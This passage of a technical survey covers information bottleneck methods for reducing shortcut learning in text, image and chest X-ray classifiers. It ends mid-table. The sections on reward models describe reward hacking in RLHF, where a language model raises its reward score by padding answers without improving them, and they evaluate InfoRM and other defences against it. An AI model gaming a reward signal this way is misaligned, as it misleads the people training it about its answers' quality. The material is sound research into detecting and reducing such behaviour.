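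On spurious correlations, rebalancing the data for the final classifier alone raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while rebalancing the data for the layers below lowered it by 0.3. On Waterbirds, a method that retrains only the final classifier scored 89.0%, against 69.1% for plain training. This method takes little compute and is worth including as a fifth version, because a bottleneck that can't match it has little practical use.

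Yang and colleagues also measured how much worst-group accuracy each selection rule loses when nobody has labelled the shortcut. They used various validation scores to choose when to stop training, and compared the results with an oracle that picks the best worst-group accuracy. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy lost 15.0 points on average over six datasets, and 30.9 on the chest X-ray collection CheXpert. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class, which needs no shortcut labels, lost only 1.8 points. But this rule wouldn't help on ColorMNIST, because a classifier that uses colour is right on about 90% of each class.

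The ranking of methods can also depend on the benchmark. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects in varied contexts. They give three criteria for a benchmark: plain training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and methods should rank similarly on other benchmarks where the shortcut causes similar difficulty. Waterbirds and CelebA meet all three, but MultiNLI, grouped by negation words, fails the third, so a ranking of methods on it may not carry over to other shortcuts.

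The safest way to report results for a bottleneck is to give both in-distribution and OOD accuracy at every β and mark the value selected by a rule fixed in advance. Zhang and Bottou (2024) do something similar in *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*. They select settings on in-distribution data for every method, but also plot the OOD results for all the settings they tried, so readers can check whether the conclusion depends on the selection.

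### Looking for the shortcut in the representation

OOD accuracy shows whether the classifier relies on the shortcut, but not whether the representation still contains it. To find out, one can freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the shortcut from the representation. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a probe to test whether VIB's representations still contained annotation artefacts.

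The probe must use data in which the shortcut and the core feature are uncorrelated. In the ColorMNIST training set, shape and colour indicate the same label on 70% of images, so a probe could predict the colour correctly 70% of the time from a representation that contains only shape. If the colours are random, the same probe scores 50%.

With a stochastic bottleneck, one should train one probe on the means and another on noisy samples. If the means separate red from green perfectly but are only ±0.1, with noise of σ = 1, a probe that sees one draw per image is right 54% of the time, so the colour seems to have been removed. A probe that averages 100 draws of the same image is right 84% of the time. A hundred dimensions that each carry the colour this faintly, with independent noise, would also give 84% from a single draw, even though each dimension looks uninformative alone. Failure on samples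 therefore shows only that the noise hides the shortcut, and the encoder may still represent it. Many networks switch off the noise at test time, which exposes the shortcut again.

Korshunova and colleagues found a case where sampling mattered. One feature matched the label 95% of the time, and 100 others were each weakly predictive but almost always right in combination. This setup resembles the one in the argument that a bottleneck should favour a few deep features over many superficial cues. When the weak features reversed at test, VIB appeared to rely on the single strong feature, but this advantage disappeared when the means were used instead of samples.

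A low probe score for the shortcut means little by itself, because a collapsed bottleneck loses the core feature too. A second probe should therefore test whether the core feature can still be recovered. The bottleneck's rate can't replace this second probe, because Adnan and colleagues found that their estimate of the information in the representation fell as networks came to rely on a shortcut.

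Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, probed for both the intended feature and the shortcut. In one of their tasks, networks had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and stroke thickness matched the label on 95% of training images. *Rebalancing* means showing the network the rare combinations of digit and thickness more often. Two of the methods penalise statistical dependence between the part of the representation used for the digit and the part used for thickness. None of the methods uses a stochastic bottleneck. The first column gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) when the link between thickness and label is reversed at test. AUROC is the chance that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

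| Training | AUROC, shortcut reversed | Probe accuracy, digit class | Probe accuracy, thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 88% | 87% | 80% |
| Rebalancing | 97% | 86% | 84% |
| Rebalancing + distance-correlation penalty | 98% | 93% | 52% |
| Rebalancing + mean-discrepancy penalty | 97% | 84% | 98% |

The three remedies do almost equally well on reversed data, but only one removes thickness from the representation. The other two leave it there and train a classifier that doesn't depend on it.

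In text, Mendelson and Belinkov found that models more robust to a shortcut usually encoded it more accessibly, across datasets and shortcuts. They tested methods that use a weak model to identify the examples a shortcut can solve and then give those examples less influence in training. One such method raised accuracy on the word-overlap test from 38.9% to 75.3%, while the accuracy of a probe for word overlap rose from 88.8% to 93.6%. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports that every method tested except the paper's own made shortcuts easier to recover. Recovering a shortcut from a model's representation therefore doesn't prove that the shortcut is doing harm, though it remains a risk if someone later trains a new classifier on the same representation.

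Mendelson and Belinkov also show why a probe's score needs a baseline. A linear probe recovered word overlap with 59.7% accuracy from a BERT with random weights and 77.4% from a pretrained BERT without fine-tuning, so much of the information was available before the network was fine-tuned on the task. They also measured how many bits it takes to send the shortcut labels to someone who has the representation, when the probe is trained as the labels are sent. This measure reflects both how accurate the probe becomes and how much data it needs.

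Retraining the original task's classifier also shows whether the encoder lost the core feature or the classifier just didn't use it. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) does this by exchanging parts between networks trained with and without a shortcut. Suppose a network trained with the shortcut misclassifies 40% of clean examples, and one trained without it misclassifies 10%. If a new classifier trained on clean data lowers the first network's error rate to 15%, its encoder accounts for 5 of the 30 extra percentage points and its old classifier for 25. The new classifier must have the same optimiser, settings and exposure to data as the old one, because small changes in training can alter which features a network uses.

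### Why a smaller gap is not an improvement

The gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy, which many papers use to summarise robustness, can shrink because the in-distribution score falls. In the study by Müller and Berens, adding a mutual-information penalty to rebalancing cut the gap on chest X-rays from 4 points to 2 because the score on the original test set fell from 88% to 86%, while the score on reversed data stayed at 84%.

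When the shortcut reverses at test, even a higher OOD score can be misleading. Suppose a ColorMNIST classifier uses only colour and scores 90% in distribution and 10% at test. If noise turns half its answers into coin tosses, it scores 70% and 30%. The gap has halved and OOD accuracy has tripled, but the classifier has learned nothing about shape.

Replacing answers with coin tosses always leaves the two scores adding up to 100%, whereas a classifier that uses only shape scores 75% on each, or 150% in total. A simpler check is to use a test set with random colours, where colour alone and coin tosses both give 50% and only shape can give more.

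### When noise hides the gradient

Research on adversarial robustness has faced a similar problem. An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change chosen to make the network fail. Attackers usually find the change by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the gradient is uninformative, the attack fails and the network looks robust, even though small changes that would make it fail still exist.

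Korshunova and colleagues suspected this of bottleneck models, which earlier papers had reported to be robust. On MNIST, they let a one-step attack change each pixel by up to half its range. That is enough to turn every image solid grey, so no classifier should beat the 10% expected from guessing. VIB still beat it, so the attack was missing changes that would have worked. They then used a 40-step attack with a smaller limit and restarted it from many random points. With enough restarts, VIB's accuracy fell to zero.

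Their deterministic control was just as informative. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, some ordinary networks with no defence outscored a network trained to resist attacks, which showed that the standard attack was unreliable. Under a stronger combination of attacks, the ordinary networks' accuracy fell to zero. Bottleneck models with fixed noise varied widely between seeds, and the best kept an accuracy of 15.8%. Some real benefit may therefore remain, but far less than the weak attack suggested.

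*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examined a defence that learns how much noise to inject. The defence passed a standard five-point checklist for hidden gradients, yet its robustness came mainly from hiding them. The paper recommends attacks that average the gradient over many draws of the noise. A probe can also miss a shortcut that is still present, so before concluding that the shortcut is gone, one should average over draws, give the probe more data and try a nonlinear probe.

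### Reading the results

| Symptom | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The deterministic bottleneck does as well as learned noise | The gain comes from the width or the added layers |
| Fixed noise at the same rate does as well as learned noise | Randomness may help, but learning where to put it does not |
| The gain appears only with oracle tuning | A good setting exists, but the training data don't reveal it |
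| The gap shrinks and OOD accuracy doesn't rise | The network got worse in distribution |
| OOD accuracy rises on reversed data but not with a randomised shortcut | Noise is turning wrong answers into guesses |
| The probe finds the shortcut in the means but not in samples | Noise covers the shortcut, and the encoder still computes it |
| Probes find neither the shortcut nor the core feature | The bottleneck has collapsed |
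| The probe finds the shortcut, but accuracy holds when it reverses | The representation contains the shortcut, and the classifier doesn't depend on it |

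## Results on text: inference datasets and preference models

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested directly whether VIB makes a language model less dependent on annotation artefacts. They fine-tuned BERT with and without a VIB layer on 6,000 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI (MNLI), less than 2% of either dataset, and measured each model's accuracy on 15 inference test sets. They called the version with the VIB layer VIBERT.

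### Accuracy on other inference datasets

VIB raised accuracy on 13 of the 15 test sets, whether the model was trained on SNLI or MNLI. The average gain was 5.51 points with SNLI and 3.83 points with MNLI. Weight decay toward the pretrained weights gained only 0.99 and 0.93 points. The table shows the test sets with the largest gains and the two where VIB didn't help.

| Test set | SNLI-trained BERT | SNLI-trained VIBERT | MNLI-trained BERT | MNLI-trained VIBERT |
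|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 50.2% | 65.7% | 59.2% | 65.6% |
| SciTail | 62.3% | 74.8% | 72.6% | 75.7% |
| ADD1 | 78.8% | 84.8% | 66.2% | 83.0% |
| SICK | 48.5% | 54.7% | 59.2% | 69.2% |
| JOCI | 42.0% | 50.7% | 45.6% | 53.9% |
| DPR | 50.8% | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MPE | 58.3% | 58.1% | 55.1% | 50.3% |

The largest loss, 4.8 points, was on MPE, a dataset that pairs each hypothesis with several premises. The averages also include test data from the training dataset, where there is little distribution shift. Without those sets, the average gains are 6.0 and 4.8 points.

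Some of these gains may not reflect better inference. Several test sets have two labels instead of three, so Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues converted the predictions. On DPR, for example, both "contradiction" and "neutral" counted as "not entailed". After training on MNLI, plain BERT, VIBERT and BERT with weight decay all scored exactly 49.95% on DPR, which suggests that all three gave nearly every pair the same answer. On a two-label set where one label is more common, a model can gain accuracy just by giving that label more often. The paper doesn't report the accuracy for each label or the score for always guessing the more common one, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

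### The hard subsets

The "hard" subsets of SNLI and MNLI are a more specific test, because they contain only pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. If VIB makes a model rely less on artefacts, accuracy should rise more on the hard subset than on the full test set. MNLI has two test sets, a matched one with the same kinds of text as the training data and a mismatched one with different kinds.

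| Training and test data | BERT, full set | BERT, hard subset | BERT, gap | VIBERT, full set | VIBERT, hard subset | VIBERT, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 80.5% | 65.7% | 14.8 | 81.8% | 68.4% | 13.5 |
| MNLI, matched | 72.7% | 59.7% | 13.0 | 74.7% | 61.2% | 13.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 72.4% | 60.6% | 11.9 | 73.1% | 61.0% | 12.0 |

On SNLI the gap shrank by 1.4 points, leaving more than 90% of it. On MNLI it grew slightly. The pattern was the same when each model was tested on the other dataset. The SNLI-trained model gained 5.0 points on the full matched MNLI set and 6.9 on its hard subset, while the MNLI-trained model gained 3.6 points on SNLI and 3.3 on SNLI's hard subset.

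VIB raised accuracy on hard examples in every case, but only the SNLI-trained model improved more on them than on the rest. SNLI has the stronger artefacts, so VIB may have had more to remove there. However, the differences are small, and the paper gives no standard deviations for these results. Hard examples may also be difficult for reasons other than artefacts, so a model that ignored artefacts completely might still be less accurate on them.

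### Probing for artefacts

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also probed each frozen encoder for artefacts. They gave the encoder only the hypothesis and trained the probe to predict the label of the pair. On SNLI development data, the probe's accuracy was 53.73% with plain BERT's representation and 36.65% with VIBERT's, where chance is about 33%. On MNLI the figures were 44.68% and 36.43%. A BERT model fine-tuned on hypotheses alone reached 61.89% on SNLI and 53.46% on MNLI.

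The apparent near-complete removal may be misleading because the researchers trained the probe on noisy samples from VIBERT's bottleneck. The probe reached only 38.20% accuracy even on its own SNLI training data, as one would expect if noise obscured a signal that the means still contained. VIBERT's representation is also narrower than BERT's, and the researchers did not probe a deterministic layer of the same width.

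The probe result is hard to reconcile with the results on the hard subsets. If the classifier had received almost no information about the artefacts, the gap on SNLI should have shrunk by much more than 1.4 points. The encoder was trained on pairs, so it may produce an uninformative output for a lone hypothesis but still use the hypothesis's wording when a premise is present. Giving the encoder full pairs with randomly chosen premises would test this, because only the hypothesis could then predict the original label.

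### How they chose the settings

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues followed earlier work on inference in choosing the settings for each of the 15 test sets by accuracy on that dataset's own development data. Because of this oracle selection, up to 15 differently tuned models may have produced the 15 results, so the average gain doesn't show what a single VIBERT model would achieve on unfamiliar data.

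VIB's search also covered more settings, with 22 combinations of 11 widths and two starting values of β, compared with seven strengths of weight decay. The best of 22 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.91 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of seven is 1.35 above it. If weight decay's whole gain of 0.99 points on SNLI came from picking the best of seven settings, and VIB's settings varied equally in accuracy, then by this rough calculation picking the best of 22 would have gained about 1.4 points. That is well short of 5.51, so selection explains the result only if accuracy varied much more between VIB's settings than between weight decay's, which is possible because the widths ranged from 12 to 384.

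The more serious problem is that the out-of-distribution comparison includes neither dropout nor the deterministic version of the layer. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues included weight decay because it was the best baseline on average in their experiments with different amounts of SNLI and MNLI data. At 6,000 examples, however, dropout did slightly better than weight decay on average over the two datasets, and it beat VIB on SNLI (81.71% against 81.29%). Without these two controls, the comparison can't show that the out-of-distribution gains come from the learned noise.

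### Small training sets

Experiments on three small datasets include the controls missing from the out-of-distribution tests. In MRPC (3,700 training examples), a model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. In STS-B (5,800), it rates how similar two sentences are. The third, RTE (2,500), is an inference dataset. The test data come from the same source as the training data, so these results concern overfitting rather than shortcuts. In the table, "deterministic layer" means VIBERT with β = 0.

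| Method | MRPC accuracy | STS-B correlation (× 100) | RTE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 87.80% | 84.93 | 67.93% |
| Dropout | 87.33% | 84.33 | 65.80% |
| Mixout | 87.03% | 85.23 | 67.70% |
| Weight decay | 87.57% | 85.00 | 68.63% |
| Deterministic layer | 88.57% | 87.10 | 69.63% |
| VIB | 89.23% | 87.63 | 70.53% |

The deterministic layer accounts for 54% of VIBERT's gain over plain BERT on MRPC, 80% on STS-B and 65% on RTE. That leaves 0.66, 0.53 and 0.90 points for the noise and the rate penalty. Each score is an average of three runs, and the standard errors of these differences are about 0.35, 0.29 and 0.80 points. None of the differences is convincing by itself, but all three favour VIBERT. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also compared plain BERT with VIBERT over 50 random seeds, and VIBERT stayed ahead on all three tasks. This makes the total gain more certain, but not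 how much of it comes from the deterministic layer, which they did not run with those seeds.

Dropout did poorly partly because the search covered only high rates. BERT normally uses a rate of 0.1, but the search ran from 0.25 to 0.85 in every layer, so tuning could not recover a model close to plain BERT. The search for weight decay, by contrast, included values small enough to change almost nothing. The result is therefore evidence only against heavy dropout throughout BERT on small datasets. With 200 film reviews from the sentiment dataset IMDB, dropout still reached 81.19%, compared with 78.96% for plain BERT and 83.05% for VIB.

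VIB's advantage over plain BERT shrank as the training set grew. The table gives the difference in percentage points on test data from the same source as the training data. Yelp is another collection of reviews.

| Training examples | SNLI | MNLI | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +2.72 | +3.65 | +4.09 | +0.70 |
| 1,000 | +1.15 | +1.20 | +0.23 | +1.26 |
| 6,000 | +0.44 | +1.11 | +0.17 | −0.52 |

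With 6,000 training examples, VIB gained about 0.4 points on SNLI's own test set but an average of 5.51 points over the 15 test sets. This is the best argument that the layer does more than reduce ordinary overfitting. It is unclear whether the larger gain would persist with all 550,000 SNLI training examples. Plain BERT would then have many more examples to learn the intended task from, and the rate penalty might matter less, as it did for in-distribution accuracy.

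### A bottleneck in every layer

VIBERT adds noise after BERT has combined its features. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Variational Information Bottleneck for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, instead put a bottleneck after every BERT layer. Their task is to judge the opinion that a review expresses about one aspect of a product or restaurant, such as the food. They report, for example, that the phrase "never had" usually occurs in positive training examples, so a model may use it as a shortcut and answer "positive" whatever the review says about the aspect.

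Their bottleneck multiplies each dimension of a layer's output by *z* = μ + σε, where μ and σ are learned but the same for every input. The penalty for a dimension is log(1 + μ²/σ²), which is twice the smallest KL term that VIB could achieve at the same signal-to-noise ratio. The method removes any dimension whose ratio μ²/σ² falls to zero, since it carries no signal. At test time the layer uses μ without noise. A second, unpruned network trains alongside the first, and a *contrastive loss* pulls the two networks' representations of the same sentence together and pushes those of different sentences apart.

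The robustness tests used reviews modified by reversing the opinion about the aspect in question, reversing the opinions about other aspects, or adding new aspects with the opposite opinion. The baseline was the same BERT-based network without the bottleneck or the contrastive loss.

| Test set | Baseline, original | Baseline, modified | Full method, original | Full method, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
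| Restaurants | 86.60% | 71.64% | 87.59% | 77.48% |
| Laptops | 78.21% | 66.30% | 81.35% | 73.21% |

Accuracy rose on both original and modified reviews but more on the modified ones, by 5.8 and 6.9 points. The gap between them therefore shrank without a loss of accuracy on the original reviews. Accuracy also rose from 74.27% to 77.43% when the model was trained on restaurant reviews and tested on laptop reviews.

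Chang and colleagues compared learned noise with dropout, but only on the original test sets. Replacing the bottleneck with random dropout while keeping the contrastive loss lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 points on five datasets. The bottleneck without the contrastive loss beat the version with neither by 1.3 to 2.0 points. These comparisons are better evidence for learned noise than the small-data results for VIBERT, because the versions compared use the same network. But the bottleneck version also prunes dimensions, the paper does not give the dropout rate, and no version isolates the effect of the bottleneck on the modified reviews. The size of the gain on the restaurant dataset is also uncertain. The method gains 1.0 points over the published baseline used in the table (86.60%), but 3.2 points over their own version with neither component (84.38%).

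One of their results goes against the concern that compression favours common groups over rare ones. In one set of restaurant reviews, only 69 of 1,748 training examples were neutral, and accuracy on the neutral class rose from 13% to 53%. The test set has just 30 neutral examples, so this is a rise from 4 correct answers to 16. In a second set with few neutral reviews, correct answers on the neutral class rose only from 6 to 9 out of 34.

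### Why shortcuts matter more in reward models

Researchers later added the VIB layer to *reward models*, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a reward model on human choices, then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People often prefer detailed answers, which are longer, so a reward model can use length as a shortcut for quality.

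RLHF trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so even a weak shortcut in the reward model can do a lot of damage. Suppose a reward model scores each answer by its quality plus 0.002 points per word. In a test set where the answers in each pair differ by at least 1 point in quality and at most 300 words in length, length changes the difference in score by at most 0.6 points, so the reward model ranks every pair correctly. But the language model could gain 2 points by adding 1,000 words of padding. Raising the score without improving the answer is called *reward hacking*. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes the general point that length can distort the size of rewards while leaving the rankings accurate, so benchmarks may not detect the distortion.

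### InfoRM

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, added a VIB layer to a reward model. The language model at its base reads a question and an answer, and a small network computes the score *r* from the bottleneck's output. For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, the loss is

−log *s*(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)) + β [KL(*w*) + KL(*l*)],

where *s* is the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−*a*)). Each answer has its own KL term and its own draw of noise. The best settings were a width of 128 and β = 0.1.

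They describe the penalty as applying only to information that is irrelevant to human preference. Formally, it is I(*X*;*S*|*Y*), the information that the representation *S* contains about the input *X* once the preference *Y* is known. This sounds more selective than ordinary VIB, but it isn't. Because *S* depends on *Y* only through *X*, the penalty equals I(*X*;*S*) − I(*S*;*Y*), and the whole objective becomes

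(1 + β) I(*S*;*Y*) − β I(*X*;*S*).

This is the ordinary bottleneck objective with β/(1 + β) in place of β, or 0.091 instead of 0.1. The training loss replaces the penalty with the usual upper bound on I(*X*;*S*), which removes this difference. If length helps predict people's choices beyond what quality predicts, length is relevant under this objective, as colour is under ordinary VIB in ColorMNIST.

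In their most informative experiment, Miao and colleagues simulated human judges with a reward model of 7 billion parameters. This model labelled the training data for smaller reward models, so its scores defined the true objective. In one version of the data, they also flipped 25% of the labels. When they trained a language model against an ordinary reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, that reward model's score kept rising while the true score eventually fell. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, with or without the flipped labels.

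The next experiment used real human preferences and a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with GPT-4 judging each pair of answers in both orders. On questions asking for help, InfoRM's answers won 54.5% of comparisons with those from a standard reward model and lost 12.0%, and the rest were ties. The usual defence against reward hacking is a *KL penalty on the language model*, which keeps its outputs close to those it gave before reinforcement learning. This penalty is separate from the KL term in the bottleneck. Against a standard reward model with this penalty, tuned to perform as well as possible, InfoRM won 49.0% and lost 19.5%. The closest comparison was with a reward model made by averaging the weights of several others, against which InfoRM won 30.3% and lost 29.2% on a separate set of general instructions.

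### Results on four language models

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, repeated the comparison with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives InfoRM's wins and losses as percentages, without ties. "Harmless" prompts test whether a model avoids harmful answers.

| Language model | Against standard, helpful | Against standard, harmless | Against standard with KL penalty, helpful | Against standard with KL penalty, harmless |
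|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58.5–13.9 | 63.6–7.6 | 64.4–9.9 | 34.9–28.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.5–8.6 | 68.6–9.5 | 70.5–9.1 | 37.6–32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1–13.4 | 69.7–5.9 | 62.1–14.7 | 29.7–37.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 40.5–20.1 | 69.2–6.5 | 63.1–12.1 | 25.1–27.3 |

InfoRM clearly beat the standard reward model in every comparison, and it beat the KL penalty on helpfulness. On harmlessness, it narrowly beat the KL penalty with two language models and narrowly lost to it with the other two. Results on a second safety dataset followed the same pattern. InfoRM's answers to harmlessness prompts also got worse late in training, which Miao and colleagues attribute to remaining reward hacking, so the bottleneck reduced the number of exploitable features but did not eliminate them.

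To deal with the rest, they used the bottleneck to detect unusual answers. They recorded where the language model's answers lay in the bottleneck's representation before reinforcement learning, and penalised new answers that lay far from this region. They measured this using *Mahalanobis distance*, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where the original answers varied little. Answers that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking tended to be outliers by this measure, while outliers in a standard reward model's representation were not a reliable sign of reward hacking. For all four language models, InfoRM with this penalty did better on harmlessness than the standard reward model with a KL penalty.

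Both InfoRM papers also measured how often the reward models predicted people's choices correctly. In the 2025 experiments, InfoRM was more accurate than the standard reward model in all 16 combinations of four language models and four out-of-distribution benchmarks, by 2.0 points on average. This gain was largest for the oldest model, Llama2-7B, at 3.5 points, and smallest for Qwen2.5-7B, at 1.3. On test data from the same source as the training data, the average gain was 0.3 points. We would expect this difference if the bottleneck removed features that don't generalise.

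### Did the bottleneck remove length?

The evidence about length is indirect. Miao and colleagues plotted answer length during reinforcement learning on twelve datasets and found that language models trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained with the standard reward model. The 2025 experiments gave the same result for Llama2-7B on two datasets. The shorter answers won most of the comparisons judged by GPT-4, so they were not worse overall by that measure. But a language model could also write less because training changed it less. A more direct test would change an answer's length without changing its content and measure how much the score changes.

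The comparisons also lack the controls that would isolate the effect of noise. The standard reward model computes its score with a single linear layer, while InfoRM has a narrow layer followed by a small network. Neither paper tests the same architecture without noise, or with dropout in place of the bottleneck, though both include ensembles and averaged reward models as baselines. For VIBERT, the equivalent noise-free control produced more than half the gain. Miao and colleagues also reported their best width and β according to win rates on harmlessness prompts, which were among those they used to compare the methods.

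Other researchers doubt that general compression reliably removes a bias. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that InfoRM places no constraint on the biased attribute itself. Their method trains a small network to predict a known bias, such as answer length, from the reward model's internal representation, and penalises the reward model for the information about the bias that this network can extract. They report that this reduces biases toward length, flattery and formatting, but each bias has to be known in advance. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes another targeted method, which gives the reward model two outputs and trains one to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The second output had almost no correlation with length and predicted preferences nearly as well as before.

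*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) raises a similar objection for language models that grade text. It warns that compression may discard robust features of meaning and keep simpler spurious ones, and proposes separating the spurious factors explicitly. These objections match the theory, since a bottleneck's training objective gives no incentive to remove a shortcut that is both simple and informative about the label.

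*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a different problem with InfoRM on mathematics. With the recommended width of 128 and β of 0.1, accuracy collapsed during reinforcement learning. The language model increasingly wrote truncated solutions or left out the final answer in the required format, so a large share of its outputs had no checkable answer. The recommended settings came from experiments on dialogue, and a smaller β might have avoided the failure. The bottleneck may have caused it by discarding the information that distinguishes a complete solution from an incomplete one. If so, shorter answers do not always mean that a reward model has stopped rewarding padding, because the same compression can also make it stop rewarding necessary steps.

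## Results on images, from occluded objects to chest X-rays

Researchers can add an irrelevant feature to images themselves and measure how much of it gets through a bottleneck, whereas in text nobody knows exactly which parts of a representation come from annotation artefacts. Achille and Soatto built a dataset for this, Occluded CIFAR, by pasting a handwritten MNIST digit over each photograph in CIFAR-10. The network has to classify the object in the photograph into one of ten classes, such as ship or dog. The digit is a *nuisance*, a feature that varies from image to image but has no connection with the label.

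### Reading the hidden digit

Achille and Soatto trained a convolutional network with information dropout to classify the objects, then trained a second network to read the digit from the first network's representation. As β increased, the second network made more errors, while the first made fewer because the noise reduced overfitting. They tested object recognition with the noise on and off, but digit reading only with the noise on. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the first network ignored the digit or the noise merely hid it.

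Kim and colleagues tested both conditions for Drop-Bottleneck and VIB, at widths of 32, 64 and 128. They trained each network on the objects, froze its encoder, and trained a linear classifier to read the digit from the encoder's output. With the noise on, raising β to about 0.1 divided by the width (0.003 at a width of 32) barely changed the error on objects for either method, but pushed the error on digits towards 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. Larger values of β also increased the error on objects.

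With the noise off, Drop-Bottleneck still mostly hid the digit, and its results came closer to those with noise as compression increased. With VIB, the digit became readable again, and raising β degraded object recognition before it hid the digit in the means. The methods differ because Drop-Bottleneck deletes its least useful features at test time, while VIB only covers them with noise. A nonlinear classifier might still have found the digit in Drop-Bottleneck's output.

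Another of Achille and Soatto's experiments used cluttered images, each containing one complete digit and 21 distractors. They measured how much information each noisy layer let through at each position. The distractors got through at low β, but at higher β the network blocked them as soon as its units covered a large enough area to tell clutter from a digit. The noise followed the content of each image so closely that a map of the noise was enough to locate the digit.

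### Why an irrelevant digit is the easy case

Encoding the digit in Occluded CIFAR takes 3.3 bits and gives no information about the object, so an ideal bottleneck discards the digit at any β above zero. Suppose instead that the digit were a shortcut, with 0 for aeroplanes, 1 for cars and so on, and that it matched the class in 90% of training images and was a random wrong digit in the rest. The digit would contain 2.5 bits of information about the label. At β = 0.003, encoding it would add 0.01 bits to the penalty but could reduce the prediction loss by up to 2.5 bits.

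A network that always recognised the object would gain nothing from the digit, but real networks make mistakes on photographs. The best bottleneck model that Samaddar and colleagues tested was 85.4% accurate on CIFAR-10 images with nothing pasted over them. Networks read MNIST digits with about 99% accuracy, so a digit that matched the class 90% of the time would be the better predictor, as colour is in ColorMNIST. Neither Achille and Soatto nor Kim and colleagues tested such a digit. Their experiments show that a bottleneck can remove what is useless for predicting the training labels, as theory predicts for any working implementation.

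### X-rays from new hospitals

A classifier of medical images can use the hospital as a shortcut for the diagnosis. Mai and Hall (2025), in *Noise Injection*, trained a classifier to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia on chest X-rays and tested it on images from hospitals outside the training data. Their main training set had only 509 images, with all 245 COVID-19 images from one collection (BIMCV-COVID-19+) and all 264 pneumonia images from another (PadChest). Any visible difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Both collections belong to the same Spanish medical network, which may have limited such differences. Mai and Hall also cropped each image to the lungs, which removes many text labels and markers.

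This study tests fixed noise rather than a bottleneck, and the noise enters at the input. During training, Mai and Hall randomly applied four kinds to the images:

- Gaussian noise, with a variance of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1;
- speckle noise, which grows with brightness;
- Poisson noise, which imitates random variation in the number of photons a detector counts;
- salt-and-pepper noise, which turns 5% of pixels black or white.

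They took these strengths from common image-processing software instead of tuning them, and they used data from the original sources to decide when to stop training. The test hospitals therefore had no influence on the settings.

Mai and Hall froze a ResNet-50, a standard vision network, after it had been trained on ImageNet, and trained only a small classifier on its features. The noise could change how this classifier weighted the features, but it couldn't remove information about the hospital from them.

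They repeated the experiment with three other pairs of sources, each pair from two countries. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over 31 random seeds. "New sources" are collections that were not used to train the classifier.

| COVID-19 / pneumonia training images | Original sources, no noise | Original sources, noise | New sources, no noise | New sources, noise | Reduction in gap (95% interval) |
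|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain / Spain | 0.886 | 0.858 | 0.827 | 0.879 | 0.039 (0.019 to 0.059) |
| Germany / US | 0.925 | 0.905 | 0.747 | 0.774 | 0.047 (0.021 to 0.072) |
| Germany / Spain | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.721 | 0.768 | 0.075 (0.062 to 0.089) |
| Spain / US | 0.895 | 0.790 | 0.661 | 0.713 | 0.156 (0.113 to 0.199) |

Noise raised the AUROC on new sources by 0.03 to 0.05 for every pair. The reduction in the gap between original and new sources is a misleading measure of where noise helped most. The largest reduction, for Spanish COVID-19 and US pneumonia images, came from a loss of 0.105 on the original sources and a gain of 0.052 on new ones, so about two thirds of it was lost performance. Accuracy on the original sources fell from 73% to 61%.

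The result for the two Spanish collections is much better. Accuracy on new sources rose from 71.4% to 79.2%, while accuracy on the original sources stayed at 77%. The classifier recognised 77.5% of the pneumonia cases from new hospitals, up from 67.3%, and about as many of the COVID-19 cases as before.

The 95% intervals cover variation between random seeds but not the choice of test images. The original-source test set for the Spanish pair has only 97 images, so an accuracy of 77% has a standard error of about 4 points from sampling alone. The corresponding set from new hospitals has 849 images and a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 7.8-point gain on that set is unlikely to be due to the choice of images.

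### What the averages hide

The AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks patients, not whether its final answers are right. The next table gives the share of COVID-19 images that the classifier recognised on new sources, along with its accuracy. Mai and Hall's tables call this share *specificity* because they coded COVID-19 as class 0. The last column gives the accuracy of always answering "pneumonia". Its values for the three international pairs are calculated from the accuracy, recall and specificity in the paper.

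| COVID-19 / pneumonia training images | COVID-19 recognised, no noise | COVID-19 recognised, noise | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, noise | Always "pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
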